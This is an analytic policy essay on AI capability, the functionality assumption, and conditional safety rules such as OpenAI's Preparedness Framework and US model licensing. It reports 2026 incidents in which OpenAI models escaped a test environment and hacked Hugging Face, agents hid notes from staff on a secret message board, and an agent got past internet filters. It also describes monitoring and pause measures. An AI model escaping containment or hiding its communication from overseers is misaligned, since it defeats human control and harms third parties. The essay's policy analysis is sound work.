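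Searle's example doesn't prove that the room lacks understanding. But anyone who says that it understands needs a reason based on how it produces its answers, because a giant look-up table, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, could give the same answers without any understanding. So even if the reply to Searle is correct, perfect performance doesn't settle whether a system understands.

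Searle's Chinese room example is meant to show that running the right program isn't enough for thinking. It doesn't show that machines can't think. Searle held that brains are machines of a kind, and that another machine might think if it had the same causal powers. If his objection succeeds, it will still apply however much a program's answers improve, unlike a report that a model fails at chess or multiplication.

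The Chinese room argument doesn't imply that a system will fail at any task. Bowman made the same point about Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to the world outside it. Other researchers cited that argument as if it showed that language models must perform badly, but a system could lack meaning in this sense and still translate very well. A law firm that wants accurate contracts could use the Chinese room without knowing whether anything in it understands Chinese, but someone deciding whether it would be wrong to shut the room down would need to know whether anything in it has experiences.

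## Making policy when ability is uncertain and changing

A government buying software needs to know whether it works, but rarely whether it understands anything. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that policy debates often skip the question of whether AI products work. Sellers assume that they do, and so do many critics, for example when they check a hiring program for bias without asking whether it can identify good employees at all. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption.

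They went through a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. The table shows the four groups of failures they found, with an example of each.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data can't reveal what the system is supposed to predict | Inferring criminality from a face |
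| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out a safety feature | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave could turn off |
| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its designers didn't plan for | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with advice on what not to do |
| Communication failure | Someone overstates or misdescribes what the system can do | Microsoft's 2018 claim that its translations from Chinese were as accurate as human ones |

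An engineering failure cut people's disability benefits in Idaho. In 2011 the state built an algorithm to limit how much help people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could get from Medicaid, a public health programme. When some allowances fell drastically, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated them, and learned only that the method was a trade secret. A court eventually ordered the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical figures, and had based the formula on the remaining third.

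Another case began when the BBC found organised cheating in English exams for international students in Britain. ETS, the company that ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for people who had taken them for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office started cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those figures are the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations. People debating whether a perfect voice detector should decide immigration cases would have overlooked this problem, because a perfect detector makes no false accusations.

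Asking whether a system works also makes ordinary legal remedies available. Raji and colleagues describe those in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers can sue if goods aren't fit for their ordinary purpose, or for a particular purpose that the seller knew about. People injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they didn't buy it, although by 2022 there had been no verdict of this kind for defective software. Discrimination cases also become easier, because an employer can't defend a test that predicts nothing.

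Some of these remedies apply only when someone has sold the system. Idaho had built its own formula, so the people who lost benefits had no seller to accuse of misleading claims. They brought a class action against the state instead.

### How well the diagnosis fits 2026

Most of the 283 cases involved systems built for one job, such as matching faces or scoring applicants, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. But some of the diagnosis doesn't depend on capability. If police records reflect where officers patrol more than where crimes happen, a better model trained on those records will only learn patrol patterns more accurately.

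General-purpose models make it harder to say what "working" means. Unlike a smoke alarm, which has one main use, a chatbot has thousands, so a buyer may struggle to show that the seller promised it would be fit for any one of them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies the taxonomy to these models and warns that some failures may appear only in real use, after a system has done well in tests. The case of the Tennessee pupils who ignored their AI tutor doesn't fit easily into any of the four groups, because the lesson could fail without any fault in the software.

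In the 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. That judgment looks worse now than it did then. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI staff later said the agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed.

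The models were capable enough to be dangerous, and the containment failed. So the functionality assumption is still a problem, but it now also applies to safeguards. In September another OpenAI agent reached the public internet through a gap in the company's filters. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI then said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

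### Three views of what to plan for

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for basing policy on present systems and the slow pace at which people adopt them. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Electricity and the internet also count as normal technologies in their sense, so the word does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

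Their prediction relies on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. They consider most advances in generative AI so far to be inventions. Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, rather than drastic measures against a superintelligence that may not arrive.

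*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece published in September 2025, calls it strange that some readers accepted the thesis that AI is normal technology because GPT-5 disappointed them. One product, it argues, should hardly change anyone's view of AI's long-run course. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's success a year later doesn't refute the thesis by itself.

Others want to prepare for human-level and stronger AI before it exists. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay it responds to is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that governance and alignment research are extremely urgent. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that humanity's handling of AI deserved a score close to 0 out of 10, though he would let people race ahead with almost any other technology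 and deal with problems as they appear.

The case for preparing early depends on lead times. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it, and a dangerous ability arrives two years after the first clear evidence that it is coming. If the government waits for that evidence, it will be a year late. If both steps took only one year, the government could safely wait, and it would know more when it wrote the law.

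Policymakers can also look for measures that are worthwhile on either view. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on some safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve. This approach doesn't require anyone to settle the argument about superintelligence, though OpenAI would be subject to the rules and so has an interest in which safeguards come first.

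A simple calculation shows where the three views can agree. Let p be the yearly probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that a measure would prevent, and C the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth its cost if

p > C / (e × L).

Suppose L is $100 billion. A reporting scheme that costs $10 million and prevents 1% of the loss is worthwhile if p is above 1%. Restrictions on training that cost $5 billion and prevent half of the loss are worthwhile only if p is above 10%. Someone who puts p at 2% should support the reporting scheme and oppose the restrictions, while someone who puts it at 20% should support both.

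Disagreements about p and e are factual, so evidence can narrow them. L is partly a matter of values because it depends on how much weight people give to lives, future generations and delayed benefits. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much power a government should have over research.

The July hack bears on one of the factual disagreements. Slow diffusion limits how fast AI can change jobs or schools, but the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test and needed no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is therefore a better guide to the effects of products than to the dangers of testing powerful models. They could reply that companies can deal with break-ins through ordinary security work, and much of OpenAI's response was work of that kind, though it also had to stop some of its training.

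### Rules written as conditionals

A rule can account for uncertainty about AI's abilities by including an "if". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer by Karnofsky published in September 2024, described commitments under which, if a model has a certain ability, its developer must have certain protections in place and must delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky accepted that even the most powerful models of the time were not capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks in question. The commitment still made sense because it required nothing until a model met the condition. It kept the "if" that is dropped in what Nordmann calls a foreshortened conditional.

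In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) later proposed six abilities that might deserve such preparation. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies now commonly include conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests, and a commitment to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities.

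A rule like this works only if people can measure whether a model meets the condition, and if the test detects the ability before it does harm. The protections must be ready by then, and someone must have a duty to apply them.

### OpenAI's threshold in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development.

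On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold for critical ability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This threshold is much easier to test than "human-level", although "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgment. OpenAI was sensible to act on its suspicion, because it needed another 25 days to confirm it.

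The timing of the test was a bigger problem. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, played no part in the July hack, so models below the Critical threshold had already done the kind of harm that the threshold was meant to prevent. They did it during an evaluation in which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking abilities. Testing for a dangerous ability can mean letting a model use it, so the containment has to work before the test begins.

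The protections weren't ready either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, and many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

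The gap in the internet filters and a second, broader pause followed a month later. During that pause, which ended on 1 October, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI called this an aspiration.

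OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had stopped giving frontier models live internet access in training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds start only after someone has noticed a problem and ordered the stop, so they aren't comparable with the two half-hour figures from August, which cover the time needed to raise an alert and to judge it.

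OpenAI's duty to act comes from its own policy. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In August the leaders slowed down, at considerable cost, and Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. This shows that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same if it were losing to a competitor. The delay was also short, with Astra coming out 27 days after the first announcement.

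In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic also says its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Outsiders need evidence for that claim, as they would for a claim about a product.

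Companies can also keep moving the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical rule from 2020 that would have paused AI development once models showed signs of deception or misalignment. Models have since shown such signs, or come close, and development continued. Some revisions are reasonable because people learn more about which abilities are dangerous, but a developer that raises the threshold whenever a model approaches it will never have to pause. Requiring outside approval for any change made after testing has begun would help prevent this.

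### The American arrangement

In the United States, the government has taken on part of this job without a clear legal duty. Executive Order 14409, from 2 June 2026, directed security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. According to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it also called for a framework through which developers could volunteer an unreleased model for assessment, giving the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

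Within weeks the government was deciding who could use new models. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful ones (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). They did not return until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, but said this should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the programme as voluntary only in name.

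The arrangement has a measurable trigger. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. Keeping the benchmark secret is somewhat justified, since developers could train a model to score low on a public one. But secrecy also means a company can't tell in advance whether its next model will qualify.

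The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Anthropic's experience shows that officials have the power to intervene. But without the published framework, outsiders can't check what response the government has prepared or whether anyone is required to act when a model crosses the threshold.

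A review shortly before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack, which happened during internal testing. A rule meant to prevent similar incidents would have to cover models still in development.

### Five rules and the cost of being wrong

The table sorts five possible rules by how much their justification depends on what AI can do.

| Rule | Kind of conclusion | Cost if its premise about ability is wrong |
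|---|---|---|
| Sellers must prove a product works before a public body buys it | Ability-independent | If nearly all products work, testing delays useful ones |
| Companies must report serious incidents | Ability-independent | If incidents are rare, some wasted administration |
| The law treats AI systems as responsible persons | Assumption-dependent | Victims may have nobody to collect damages from |
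| A person must review every decision | Reversing, if the aim is accuracy | Reviewers overrule correct decisions, or approve wrong ones |
| Developers must add safeguards when a model reaches a set ability | Ability-independent as a rule, though the duty starts only at the threshold | Harm comes first if the threshold is too high, needless delay if it is too low |

Requiring proof that a system works before buying it would have helped in Idaho. The state could have run its formula on past cases and compared the results with careful individual assessments before it cut anyone's allowance. But the test has to measure how well the system does the job it will be used for. Narayanan notes on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful, so a high benchmark score shouldn't count as proof.

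Incident reporting is the least burdensome of the five if it proves unnecessary, because a company with few incidents has little to report. At present the public depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is based on a news article, and a monitor that relies on news can't record events that never reach the press. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US law and policy, called voluntary reports insufficient at an event LawAI co-hosted, and asked for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate serious incidents. Even a legal duty would not have made OpenAI report the agents' message board before it knew the board existed, so reporting rules also depend on monitoring.

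Legal personhood needs the most care, because the phrase covers different proposals. Corporations are legal persons without having minds, and a legislature could give an AI system a similar status for practical reasons, such as letting it hold an insurance fund. That assumes little about AI, but holding the system responsible for its actions instead of its developer assumes that it has the agency to be responsible. If it doesn't, a company could escape liability by blaming a system that owns nothing. On the other hand, if an AI system did have experiences, a law that denied it any protection could allow serious cruelty.

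Mandatory review can fail even when the system is bad and people could do better. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals were supposed to catch the formula's mistakes, but felt that questioning its results was "beyond my authority and my expertise", as one account put it. A review rule must therefore give reviewers the power and knowledge to disagree with the system. Studies of human–AI teams suggest that once the system makes better decisions than the reviewers, having them review every case may add errors. Someone who thinks people have a right to a human decision can still support the rule, but should defend it as a matter of rights and accept any loss of accuracy.

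Setting a threshold too low may do much less harm than setting it too high. A developer loses time and computing power if the threshold is too low, as OpenAI did in its August pause. If it is too high, a model could attack the systems of people who had no say in where the developer set it. This is a reason to start low and raise the threshold as evidence accumulates, unless the delay would hold back something equally important, such as a model that would help defenders fix security flaws.

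None of the five depends on the limitations of current systems. A ban on using AI for some task because current systems do it badly would depend on them, and it should state what test a new system would have to pass.
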